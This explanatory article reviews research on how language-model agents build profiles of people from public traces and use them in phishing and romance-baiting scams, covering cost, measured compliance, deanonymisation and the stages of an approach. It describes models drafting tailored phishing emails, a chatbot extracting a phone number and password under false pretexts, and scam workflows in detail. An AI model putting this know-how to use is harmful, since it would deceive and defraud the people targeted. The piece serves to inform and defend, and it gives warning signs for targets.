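# How language-model agents use personal details in social-engineering conversations, and how much it raises compliance

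## What is a personalised social-engineering approach, and what do language models change?

Social engineering is deceiving people into giving information, money or access, rather than breaking into a system technically. For example, an intruder might persuade a receptionist to open an office door instead of picking the lock. The US standards agency NIST lists several definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broadest also covers fraud and unauthorised access, and describes the deceiver associating with the person "to gain confidence and trust".

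A personalised approach seeks the target's trust by using details about them, such as their employer, a colleague's name or a current project. A person once had to find those details, judge which mattered and write a message around them. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. Researchers have had to measure the effects on cost and persuasiveness separately, because an approach that costs less to produce is not necessarily more persuasive.

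### Phishing, pretexts, profiles and agents

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually email, though the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, also counts text messages and voice calls. In generic phishing, the sender sends the same fraudulent message to many people. For example, a notice about an undelivered parcel might go to people across a town, including some who ordered nothing. According to the ICO, most phishers send in bulk and expect only a few successes. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, as when a choir's treasurer receives a note about the hall the choir hired last week. *Phishing attacks*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly distinguishes indiscriminate mass campaigns from targeted attacks, in which attackers use information about a company or its staff to seem more convincing.

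Personalised and generic messages are hard to separate in practice, because a message that mentions only the recipient's employer could go to thousands of people. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat tailoring as a matter of degree. They define personalisation depth as how much information about the recipient is available to whoever writes the message. Their survey used four levels. The shallowest supplied only the recipient's workplace, and the deepest added the person's name, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project.

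A pretext is the invented story and role that make a request seem legitimate. Nearly every phishing message has one, such as a warning that a mailbox is full. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses "pretexting" more narrowly, for attackers who build a trusted relationship through made-up scenarios, often by voice. A caller who poses as the new technician, chats about the office move and only then asks for a login code is pretexting, while an email with a link and a warning about a full mailbox is phishing. The report counts the two separately, with pretexting accounting for 6% of breaches and phishing for 16%. Both percentages cover breaches of organisations, so they don't show how common either is in fraud against private individuals.

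A target profile is a summary of a person's name, work, interests and contacts, assembled from public sources. For example, a choir's website might name its treasurer, a running club might list the same name among its race finishers, and an employer's staff page might give that person's job title. Each fact is trivial on its own, but together they form a profile. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, note that profiling from such messy material used to need so much expertise that experts thought it impractical on a large scale.

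A language-model agent is a language model run in a program that lets it search, remember and act over several steps. A model on its own can suggest a restaurant, while an agent can also check the opening hours, retrieve a stored note that the user eats no fish, and book the table. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, date the shift to agents from 2020 onwards, as developers connected models to document retrieval and outside tools. Some automated systems in this field are not full agents. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran their models through a fixed sequence, from web search to profile to email, so no model decided what to look up next.

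### Three different things called personalisation

The word "personalisation" covers at least three techniques, which often occur together but rest on different information.

One kind of personalisation uses facts about the person, as in the note about the hired hall, which could come from a stranger. Another imitates someone the person knows. For example, the treasurer gets a message that appears to come from the conductor, and it may contain no other personal detail. The last kind adapts to what the person says during a conversation. A stranger may begin with no information, hear that the treasurer's father is ill, and ask after him the next day. Because the target supplies this information, removing personal details from public web pages would not have kept it from the stranger.

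TechRadar, in *These Russian and Iranian hackers are fooling vital industries*, reported an NCSC warning about two hacking groups, SEABORGIUM and TA453, whose methods do not require a language model. The groups studied their targets on social media and professional networks, created fake profiles to impersonate people the targets knew, and opened with harmless contact to establish a relationship.

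A study that sends each person a single email can test the use of personal facts, and perhaps imitation, but it cannot test adaptation, because the message is fixed before the recipient responds. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) starts from this gap. It describes social engineering as often a progressive, adaptive dialogue over many turns, and examines it through 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model plays the scammer and another the victim. Since no human was deceived, the results show how models behave and are only indirect evidence about people.

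The effects of personal details and of imitating a particular sender are also hard to separate. Francia and colleagues controlled how much information the model received but let it choose the apparent sender. When they sorted the messages afterwards, those from a named person who mentioned the recipient's coworker did better than those from a department. But the model received a coworker's name only at the most detailed level of information, so the sender and the amount of detail changed together.

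### The trade-off between reach and tailoring

For most of the history of online fraud, an attacker could reach many people or study a few. Cormac Herley set out the economics in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A scalable attack costs almost the same whether it goes to a thousand people or a million. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so it reaches far fewer, and the attacker has to compensate by choosing people worth more than average. This works only if value is both visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. Wealth meets both conditions. Fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, because a small number of very large fortunes pull the average up, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore everyone else.

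The cost of research strongly affects whether personalised fraud is profitable. If *c* is the cost of approaching one person, *p* the chance that the approach succeeds and *V* the sum taken when it does, the expected profit per person is *p* × *V* − *c*. The fraudster breaks even when *V* equals *c* divided by *p*. In an invented example, research and writing take 20 dollars' worth of labour per target, and one target in fifty pays. The fraudster must then take 1,000 dollars from each victim to break even. If the labour costs 10 cents, the break-even sum falls to 5 dollars at the same success rate.

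*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, points out that an attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. For this reason, many people with careless security habits stayed unharmed.

Fraudsters also waste labour on people who yield nothing. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats these people as false positives. As potential victims become rarer in the population, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls sharply. Each false positive wastes more labour when the fraud relies on conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a fraud that builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers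 the victim into a false investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Operators dropped unpromising contacts early, judging them by apparent wealth and by signs of susceptibility such as loneliness.

Industry figures are consistent with tailoring being rare and selective. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. This contrast shouldn't be attributed to personal details alone, because attackers may save tailored messages for the most valuable organisations and also work harder on every other part of those attacks. Breaches would then be concentrated at those organisations however much the details contribute.

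### Which parts of the labour a model removes

A model can take over much of the reading, summarising and drafting. It can condense scattered pages about a person into a profile, write fluently in a language the fraudster barely knows, and produce the thousandth message as easily as the first. It can also keep a conversation going, which removes some of the labour that Gressel and colleagues found in the compounds. Du and colleagues see uses for models from researching a target to the final theft.

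In an early demonstration, Julian Hazell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draft individual phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament (*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, 2023). The messages drew on the members' public Wikipedia pages and cost a fraction of a cent each. An earlier system, SNAP_R, had already automated the tailoring of phishing tweets, producing them six times faster than a human with a similar click rate, but it took considerable expertise to set up. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the key steps in a few hours. A sample message from the older GPT-3 could have been sent to any member, while one from GPT-4 used details of the recipient's career and family background.

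Hazell concluded that language models reduce the mental effort, money and skill an attacker needs. The difference in effort between generic phishing and spear phishing had narrowed, so customised attacks on ordinary people might become profitable.

As Czybik and colleagues point out, nobody sent those messages to the politicians. The demonstration therefore showed that tailored text had become cheap to produce, but not whether anyone would fall for it. Hazell conceded that parts of the emails could seem exaggerated or contrived. Members of parliament are also easy to research because, unlike most people, each has an encyclopaedia page about their life and work.

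Hazell showed a fall in part of *c*. The fraudster still has to pay for the rest, which includes getting messages delivered, collecting the money and hiding where it went. The success rate *p* could rise or fall, because a wrong or misplaced detail can expose a fraud that a vaguer message would have concealed. But automation can be profitable even if *p* does not rise. A machine-written message that works half as often as a human's still brings in more for the same spending if it costs a hundredth as much.

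### What studies count as success

Estimating *p* means deciding what counts as success, and researchers have chosen different events.

The most common measure of compliance is the click, when a recipient opens the link in a message. Clicks are easy to record, but Czybik and colleagues describe their click rates as a measure of initial engagement, since a real attacker would go on to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Entering a password or other data on a fake page is a stronger sign that the target believed the message. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment across roughly 9,000 employees of a large US public university, followed up 34 people who had entered data and asked them why. Disclosure means the target reveals a fact, in a reply or on the telephone, and may not involve a link. Installation means the target puts an app or program on a device,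 which usually takes several deliberate actions. Gressel and colleagues recorded whether people did what a chat partner asked of them during a week-long acquaintance.

Click intention is a person's survey answer that they would open a link. The 180 working adults surveyed by Francia and colleagues knew that every message was simulated phishing. For each message, they had to choose whether to open the link, investigate, delete or report, with no option to ignore it. Such answers can show which of two messages the same person finds more believable, but they cannot predict how many people would click when busy and unwarned.

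Even two click rates may not be comparable. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of participants clicked on fully automated personalised emails, while Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for their own. This doesn't show that one system was five times as good, because the studies differed in size and in their comparison emails. The first divided 101 participants among four groups, so if the groups were about equal, one person's click changed the result by about four percentage points. The second involved about 7,700 people at a university. In the first study, 12% of the control group clicked, compared with 3.9% of recipients of generic emails in the second. According to ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, the NCSC warned companies against relying on click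 rates alone when the sophistication of the test emails can change. The NCSC also recommends counting how many people report a suspicious message, which a click rate doesn't measure.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

The same result can look large or small depending on how it is reported. Suppose 1,000 people in a trial receive a generic message and another 1,000 receive a tailored one.

| | Generic | Tailored |
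|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who click | 50 | 100 |
| Click rate, of messages delivered | 5% | 10% |
| Odds of a click | 50 to 950, or 0.053 | 100 to 900, or 0.111 |

If the click rate rises from 5% to 10%, the difference is 5 percentage points, or five more clicks for every hundred messages delivered. The ratio is 2, which authors may also report as "twice as many" or "100% more". The odds are the number of people who click divided by the number who do not, and they rise by a factor of 2.1. The ratio and the odds ratio are close when events are rare but can differ widely when events are common. For example, a rise from 40% to 80% also has a ratio of 2, but the odds rise from 0.67 to 4, a factor of six.

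The click rate also depends on whether you divide clicks by messages sent or messages delivered. If a filter had stopped 250 of 1,250 tailored messages, the same 100 clicks would be 10% of messages delivered but 8% of messages sent.

Verizon's data provide a real example of a ratio that sounds bigger than the absolute difference. In simulated attacks, the median click rate was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a company that supplied some of the data, gives the medians as 2% and 1.4%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, or six extra clicks per thousand.

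Odds need the most care because readers tend to mistake them for probabilities. Francia and colleagues found that the odds of someone saying they would click rose by 28% with each added level of personal detail. In an invented example where 20% of people say they would click at one level, the odds are 0.25. A 28% increase raises the odds to 0.32, or about 24% of people, which is a rise of about four percentage points.

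## What can an agent learn about a person from public traces?

Francia and colleagues gave their model the coworker's name and the shared project that made its messages personal. A fraudster first has to find such details, which are scattered across staff pages, club results, local news, photographs and years of posts.

### From scattered pages to a profile

Suppose an agent starts with the choir treasurer's name and the town where the choir sings. It searches for pages that mention them and decides which are about the right person, since a dentist in the same town may share the name. From those pages it extracts facts stated outright, such as a job title or a finishing time in a local race. It also infers some facts that the pages don't state. A post about a child's first day at secondary school suggests a parent in middle age, and a harbour in the background of several photographs suggests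 where the family lives. Finally, the agent condenses the results into a summary short enough to use.

Older automated methods were poor at deciding which pages belong to the same person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They measured how many people each method could find while keeping 99% of its matches correct. A method that predates language models found 0.1%, and choosing the account with the most similar text found 4.4%. When a language model compared the leading candidates and judged which one fitted, the share rose to 45.1%.

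Reconciling contradictions is also hard, because people joke, exaggerate and change their circumstances. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divided the work among four agents, one of which only checked the growing profile for inconsistencies and duplicates. They masked names and places in tweets by well-known people, then tested whether a model could name each person from the finished profile. With GPT-4, profiles built by extraction alone led to the right name 72% of the time, compared with 92% for profiles built by all four agents. The model could draw on information about famous people from its training data, so neither figure applies to people who are not well known.

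### Stated, inferred, leaked and volunteered facts

A stated fact is one that somebody has published. The publisher is often an employer or a club, and the person may not know the page exists. An inferred fact is a conclusion drawn from clues, like the parent's age above, and it may not be written down anywhere.

A leaked fact comes from records that were meant to stay private, such as a shop's customer database. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, describe breached data as costly and hard to obtain, while public social media offers interests, relationships and recent events for free. The line between leaked and public data can blur, because criminals also sell bulk copies of public profiles on hacker forums (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025, *When LLMs Go Online*). Language models are another possible source of leaks. Du and colleagues' survey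 of privacy risks cites research in which models reproduced names, addresses and phone numbers from their training text. It also describes stored chatbot conversations as a rich collection of habits, preferences and secrets, which an intruder might steal.

A volunteered fact is one the target supplies during the conversation. According to research cited in *Beyond PII* (2025), people are likely to disclose more than they intend when a chatbot is persuasive and seems human.

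Where a detail comes from affects whether the person targeted can remove it. Taking down a web page removes the facts stated there, but not leaked ones. The source also affects how to interpret the research, because a system that copies phone numbers accurately may still be bad at guessing incomes.

### How accurately an agent collects stated facts

Kim and colleagues tested how well agents collect stated facts about computer science professors at ten leading universities. Given only a university's name, the agents had to list its computer science professors, then find each one's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page. The most capable version could search the web, open pages and follow links.

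| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Each percentage is a share of the professors in the top row, so professors whom the agent never named don't count against it. The agents also had five tries at each person's details, and the researchers counted a success if at least one try matched information online. An agent that returned one correct phone number and four wrong ones therefore succeeded. A fraudster who asked once and trusted the answer would probably do worse. The 95.9% figure is not the share of returned answers that are correct, which is the usual meaning of "precision", although the paper's abstract uses that word for it.

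Collecting one person's details took about nine seconds and cost 2.2 cents on average, but the researchers measured this on a simpler agent that could search but not open pages, and was less effective at finding office addresses and phone numbers. Google's Gemini refused the collection task. All the models date from mid-2024, so the results are a poor guide to the most that agents can do now.

Professors are unusually easy to research because universities publish their contact details. Students had fewer details online, and only the agent that could follow links could list even their names reliably. People outside universities were harder still to research. Kim and colleagues had models write emails to 60 volunteers, given only each volunteer's email address. Among the academic researchers, at most 12.1% said that an email contained no accurate information about them. Among people in other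 jobs, the figure reached 40.7% (11 of 27), even when the model had searched the web.

The volunteers also said what they would do with each email, though nobody received any of them in an inbox. Web search raised the share who said they would click from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o, and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude, a difference of three people. The abstract reports that agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%, but that figure is the share of volunteers who said they would click on one type of email, in which the apparent sender and the recipient belonged to different organisations.

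### Inferring what nobody wrote down

An agent can infer details that a person never stated. Du and colleagues' system inferred that a Reddit user was tall from the user's worry about fitting into a small sports car. Across 250 active users of Reddit, where most people post under invented names, the system produced an average of 86 separate facts per person. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed anything that identified them outright.

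Such inferences are hard to check because the users are anonymous. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 of the inferred facts and agreed with every one that the system had given a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5. But they judged only whether each fact followed from the posts, so if a user had consistently lied about being a nurse, the system and both reviewers would have agreed on the wrong job.

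Du and colleagues also tested the system on 300 fictional people whose characteristics were known in advance. With GPT-5, it got occupation right 97.5% of the time, location 89.7%, age 84.8% and income 78.9%. They warn that these fictional people's posts differ considerably from real ones. They found comparable accuracy on real tweets by academics and doctoral students, with about 90% of the inferred facts matching the person's homepage or professional profile. However, academics write formally and explicitly about themselves. The Reddit users had each written several hundred posts or comments, and the system works less well on people who post little.

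An agent can infer broad facts about a person more reliably than the specific ones that would help a fraudster. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested whether four models could infer people's occupations from 50 of their tweets. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did well with broad job categories and worse with narrow ones. A fraudster who wants to mention a treasurer's work gains little from knowing only that the person has an office job. An agent can also easily confuse related facts, such as where someone lives and where they grew up, since people may write fondly and often about a town they left decades ago. The method in *GraphProfiler* (2026) treats these two places separately for that reason.

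Models may also guess personal details from very little information. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models only Twitter usernames and compared the models' answers with survey responses from 1,384 account holders. Both models were right more than half the time on age, gender and social class. The age result is less impressive because one of the four age bands ran from 25 to 64 and the median participant was 33, so a model that always chose that band would probably have scored well too.

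The same researchers created 48 artificial accounts, and Twitter suspended 21 of them. The models still answered questions about the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and picture, and were about as accurate on gender and politics as they were for the working accounts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent profiling was guesswork from a first name or a face.

### Connecting a pseudonym to a real person

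Many people write more freely under an invented name. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who shared sensitive information tended to avoid details that could identify them. This separation protects people from fraud as well as embarrassment, because a stranger who wants to exploit someone's debts needs to know both that the debts exist and how to contact the person.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to work out who each person was. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each search cost between one and four dollars, far less than paying an investigator for several hours.

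The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page have little reason to hide. The agent did less well on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which the publisher had partly redacted to protect the interviewees. It identified 9 of 33, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

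People who have written more are easier to match across accounts. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues divided each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. When the two sets had one film in common, they could match 3.1% of users while keeping 90% of the matches correct. With ten or more films in common, they could match 48.1%. An unusual combination of films can identify someone even when no single comment does. Every person in these experiments had a correct match to find. Outside a laboratory, many people have no second account, so any match an agent proposes for them is wrong.

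### What a few Instagram posts are enough for

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a study from the University of Texas at Arlington and Louisiana State University, followed the process from public posts to finished emails. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues chose 200 accounts at random from 10,000 public Instagram accounts and gathered 3,268 posts, at most 20 per account. A model turned the photographs into written descriptions and extracted the captions. The researchers measured how much each further post added and concluded that 10 to 15 posts were enough for an attacker to write an email, although later posts still contained new names of people, places and organisations, at a rate of roughly one every two posts.

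Five models wrote 17,916 emails from this material. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are commercial, while Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B can be downloaded by anyone. The emails could refer to a hobby, a birthday or a recent trip, whereas Czybik and colleagues had worked mainly from fixed facts such as job title and employer. But each email typically used one or two real details about its target. A profile contained eight or nine distinct names of people, places and the like, while an email contained between 17 and 50, most of which the model had made up.

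For comparison, the researchers used 3,937 real fraudulent emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing. A panel of three models judged all the emails. It found several personal details in 75% to 92% of the model-written emails, depending on which model wrote them, and in 8.6% of the real ones. It rated the sender as credible in 57% to 88% of the model-written emails and 15.4% of the real ones. GPT-4 scored highest on both measures and Llama 3.3 lowest. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the social-media material rather than to fluent writing, but their comparison can't establish this because it included no emails that the same models wrote without personal material. The real emails were also a weak baseline. The researchers had classified them as spear phishing, but with so few containing several personal details,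 they look more like generic phishing.

Seventy American adults then rated a small selection of the emails. Half saw model-written emails, half saw real phishing emails, and both groups also saw some genuine workplace messages. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is extremely suspicious, the model-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the model-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine messages, which they rated 3.11. Weak personalisation appeared in seven of the ten model-written emails rated most suspicious, but in only two of the ten rated least suspicious.

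These readers rated screenshots of messages meant for other people, so they could not check the details against their own lives. They would have counted an invented holiday in Lisbon as a personal touch, although the real recipient would know they had never been there. The study did not try to deceive anyone in their own inbox. Its ratings are good evidence that such emails look ordinary to an outsider, but they don't establish whether the people whose posts supplied the details would have believed them.

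### How profiles go wrong, and what this means for the target

Agents sometimes combine details from different people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the search-only agent returned wrong contact details because it read the short extracts in search results, which often mixed the details of several professors. If an email says the choir treasurer runs the dentist's practice, the treasurer has good reason to delete it. But a message with the right choir, the right concert and one wrong phone number may look like a clerical slip. The dentist may also receive a message meant for someone else or have their details used in an unrelated fraud.

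Old facts are harder to dismiss because they were once true. Phone numbers change and web pages list different ones, which is partly why Kim and colleagues allowed five tries. A message that mentions a job the treasurer left six years ago might seem to come from a pension scheme with outdated records, so the error could even make the story more believable.

Models also invent things. When Kim and colleagues asked Claude to list professors without access to the web, it produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. Its lists of students were much less accurate. Targets can easily spot an invention about themselves, but a colleague or relative whom they ask for advice usually can't. Targets may not suspect an invention they have no way to check, such as a new employee at the choir's bank. A wrong inference about an illness or a bereavement can hurt the target even if the fraud fails.

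An agent can avoid some of these errors by leaving out details it is unsure of, as the one in the Hacker News experiment did when it declined to name a person. But a fraudster has limited reason to insist on accuracy. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of their automated profiles accurate, and each profile cost only a few cents, so an attacker loses little on the inaccurate ones beyond some wasted messages. A fraudster who can hold a conversation may keep even those targets, because the first message can be vague and people often correct a stranger's mistake about them without noticing that they have supplied a new fact.

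## What stages does such an approach go through?

Researchers usually divide a social-engineering approach into stages because the target sees something different at each stage and can stop the approach in a different way. Two published models cover most of the approaches described here.

### Two stage models

In their survey of privacy risks, Du and colleagues use a four-stage model from an earlier review. During investigation, the attacker gathers information about the target from social media, job sites and other online sources. During planning, the attacker chooses a tactic that suits this information. During contact, the attacker builds trust and persuades the target to do something harmful, such as opening a link. During execution, the attacker steals data or money, or takes control of a computer.

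Gressel and colleagues describe three stages of romance-baiting, using details from interviews with people who worked in these scams. In the Hook, operators write to large numbers of people and sort those who reply. In the Line, they build trust over weeks or months. In the Sinker, they steer the victim onto a fraudulent investment platform.

The models' stages don't match one to one. In the four-stage model, the attacker researches the target before writing. The romance-baiting operator writes first and researches the people who answer, so the Hook contains most of the investigation as well as the start of contact.

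| Four-stage model | Place in romance-baiting | What the deceiver wants | What the target sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Mostly in the Hook, by asking | Facts that support a story, and signs of money | Nothing, or friendly questions |
| Planning | Persona before the Hook, decision to continue during it | A pretext that survives questions | Nothing |
| Contact | Start of the Hook and all of the Line | A reply, then trust | A stranger who becomes familiar |
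| Execution | Sinker | Money, a password or access | A request that seems to follow from the conversation |

*Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, describes an influential model by Monica Whitty that has five stages: an ideal profile, grooming, a request for money, sexual abuse and revelation. Not every victim goes through all of them, so a request for money can be fraudulent even if it comes on the second day.

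### Before the first message

During investigation and planning, the most useful personal details give a stranger a reason to write. Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2023 that SEABORGIUM and TA453, the two hacking groups in the NCSC's warning, posed as respected experts and journalists and used supposed conference invitations. Someone who speaks at conferences would find such an invitation ordinary, so the attacker mainly needs to know the target's field.

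Planning also includes choosing a persona that few people will question. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about posing as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The job explained the persona's money, and most men wouldn't ask much about it.

The target doesn't see this preparation, but the choice of email address can reveal it. Both groups wrote mainly to personal accounts. According to a 2023 government advisory on SEABORGIUM, by then known as Star Blizzard, this may have been a way around the security controls on workplace networks. The advisory was published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Computer Weekly reported another possible reason from the NCSC, that people are more inclined to trust someone they have given their personal address to. A professional invitation sent to an address the sender had no professional reason to know is therefore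 worth checking, which the recipient can do by contacting the supposed sender through the website of the sender's employer.

### First contact and screening

A romance-baiting operator may start with no personal details. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), Acharya and Holz analysed 2,570 victims' accounts, of which 1,593 described the first contact. Those contacts came on 16 platforms, through dating apps, social media and text messages that seemed meant for someone else.

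The operator first tries to get a reply, then gathers enough information to decide whether the person is worth weeks of work. One former worker told Gressel and colleagues that the first few chats had to establish the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue. Nearly all of these are ordinary small talk, so the target is unlikely to notice the screening. Investment experience is the exception, and it is a warning sign when a stranger asks about it within days of a chance meeting.

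Operators also dropped people who rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. A target can therefore end an approach at this stage by being sceptical, without proving it is a fraud.

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, observed how fraudsters screen targets by posing as targets themselves. They created 37 fictional people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, waited for fraudsters to write, and had a language model reply under human supervision. In seven weeks, 4,725 accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. Many fraudsters tested whether the target was real. They asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations, and some used "alaye", a code word by which Nigerian fraudsters recognise one another and avoid wasting time. A target could easily mistake such tests for the caution of an honest person who has met fake accounts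 before.

The fraudsters' accounts had a median age of about 60 days and a median of 18 followers. But a tenth of them were more than two years old, so an established account doesn't show that its owner is honest.

### The move to a private channel

Fraudsters often try to move the conversation off the platform where they met the target. In Spokoyny and colleagues' conversations of at least ten turns, 63.4% of fraudsters asked to move to another app. About a third of the conversations moved, but the system could only follow them to WhatsApp, so a real person might have moved more often.

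The first mention of another platform came after a median of 11 messages, long before most fraudsters brought up payment. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp had a median of 55 or 73 messages, depending on where they began, compared with about 20 for those that stayed on the original platform. The move may not have caused the difference, since a conversation had to last a while before it could move.

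The fraudster usually tells the target that the new app is more private or convenient. Switching removes the risk that the original platform will detect the fraud. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that operators also persuaded people to delete their dating apps, as proof that both sides wanted a serious relationship. The real reason was that the operators' dating accounts would soon change.

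Honest people also ask to switch apps, so that request alone is a weak sign of a scam. A request to delete the original app is a stronger sign, because deleting it makes the stranger's first profile harder to check or report. The target can decline to move and see whether the stranger stays interested.

### Rapport and gradual self-disclosure

In the Line stage, the deceiver tries to become part of the target's daily life. They send morning greetings, photographs of meals and questions about how the day went. The useful details are now the target's routines, values, family and worries, few of which a stranger could find online.

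The deceiver also gradually shares invented personal details, such as a childhood or a past relationship, and the target responds with true ones. Of the victims Acharya and Holz studied, 1,427 described how the relationship developed. In 291 of these accounts it began as a friendship with casual conversation, and 278 mentioned trust built through personal stories, empathy and constant contact. Some described talk of commitment or a prosperous future together.

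Pressure is often absent at this stage. Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to classify how the fraudsters built trust, and it identified liking and affinity in 95.7% of conversations but urgency or scarcity in only 6.7%. By contrast, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* found urgency in 78% of its simulated English conversations and 51% of the Chinese ones. The simulated scammers had at most ten turns to succeed, while Spokoyny and colleagues excluded frauds in which the demand comes at once. These figures therefore don't show how common urgency is in fraud generally, but someone who watches only for urgency could miss a patient fraudster.

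Some reassuring behaviour is also misleading. In the decoy conversations, fraudsters warned their targets about scammers and asked whether they had met any. Spokoyny and colleagues interpret this as a way of making later requests less suspicious. A brief video call is weak evidence of identity, because operators sometimes use face-swapping software or a stand-in. A more useful warning sign is a change of subject from friendship or romance to the person's own success with investments.

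### How answers enlarge the profile

The deceiver keeps investigating the target throughout the conversation. When the target answers a question, the deceiver adds the answer to the profile and uses it in a later message. That message seems more attentive than the one before, so the next question feels natural and the target may answer more fully. After a few rounds, much of the profile may consist of facts that were never public.

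In a 28-day conversation recorded by Spokoyny and colleagues, a fraudster asked a decoy, played by a language model, about sleep. The decoy replied that it tried to be in bed by 11 p.m., and the fraudster claimed to go to bed at about 11:30. The fraudster could not have found the decoy's bedtime through a web search, because the model had just made it up.

Facts gathered this way are often better than those in a public profile. They are usually current, and they belong to the right person.

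Language models make the loop easier to maintain. A worker with dozens of simultaneous conversations can easily forget whose father is ill. Gressel and colleagues found that operators now paste a victim's chat history into ChatGPT, which drafts a reply based on it. An agent with a stored memory could draft such replies without anyone pasting in the history.

A chatbot can also collect facts under the pretext of being helpful. In *Power of Words* (2025), researchers set up a chatbot to obtain private information. When a user asked it for advice on managing time before exams, it got the user's phone number by offering a reminder service that did not exist. In another conversation, it used a plausible pretext to ask for a password, but the user refused because company policy forbade sharing it. The chatbot immediately went back to the work task, so the user had little reason to realise that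 the question was an attack.

A deceiver can learn from ordinary objections which kind of request might succeed. One romance-baiting victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing to invest because it seemed risky. The fraudster praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort. Later he suggested that the victim instead help manage his account and decide how much to invest.

The loop can also reach the victim's contacts. Once SEABORGIUM and TA453 had a victim's password, they could read the victim's email, and they set up forwarding rules to keep monitoring it. They also used the victim's contact list for further phishing, according to SecurityWeek. A contact who had never spoken to the attackers could then receive a message that drew on the victim's private emails.

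When a message contains a surprisingly personal detail, the target can consider where the sender might have learned it and search the earlier conversation for it. If the target supplied the detail, it is not evidence of who the sender is.

### From the first small request to the loss

The first request is often small or seems to benefit only the target. In the 28-day conversation, the fraudster moved to WhatsApp on day 5, then mentioned an article about Bitcoin and offered to teach the decoy about investing. By day 12, the fraudster was asking the decoy to install a trading app from outside the official app store. Spokoyny and colleagues note that many fraudsters never ask for money but lead the victim to ask whether they can invest.

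Few conversations included concrete payment details, and those details usually appeared late. A cryptocurrency address appeared in 2.9% of conversations, first coming up after a median of 74 messages. An account with the payment service Cash App appeared in 3.7%, after a median of 70.

In the Sinker stage, senior operators take over from the workers who built the relationship. They need to know the victim's savings, investments and reasons for wanting money. The victim sees small profits and can often withdraw real money, which makes the platform seem genuine, and then invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the larger sums, the operators invent fees, freeze the account or blame a system error. A successful small withdrawal is therefore not a reliable sign that the platform is genuine, and a demand for more money before a withdrawal is a strong sign of fraud.

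In other frauds, the deceiver wants a password or an identity number. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes a conversation between two language models, one playing a false immigration officer and the other a woman with a pending citizenship application. The officer asks for her Social Security number, and she asks for an official way to verify his identity. He replies that public channels can't confirm the review and that the secure portal requires her number. After he warns that delay threatens her immigration status, she provides it. The warning sign is that he requires her number before she can verify his identity. A genuine office has a public telephone number that she could look up.

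### A professional pretext or a relationship of weeks

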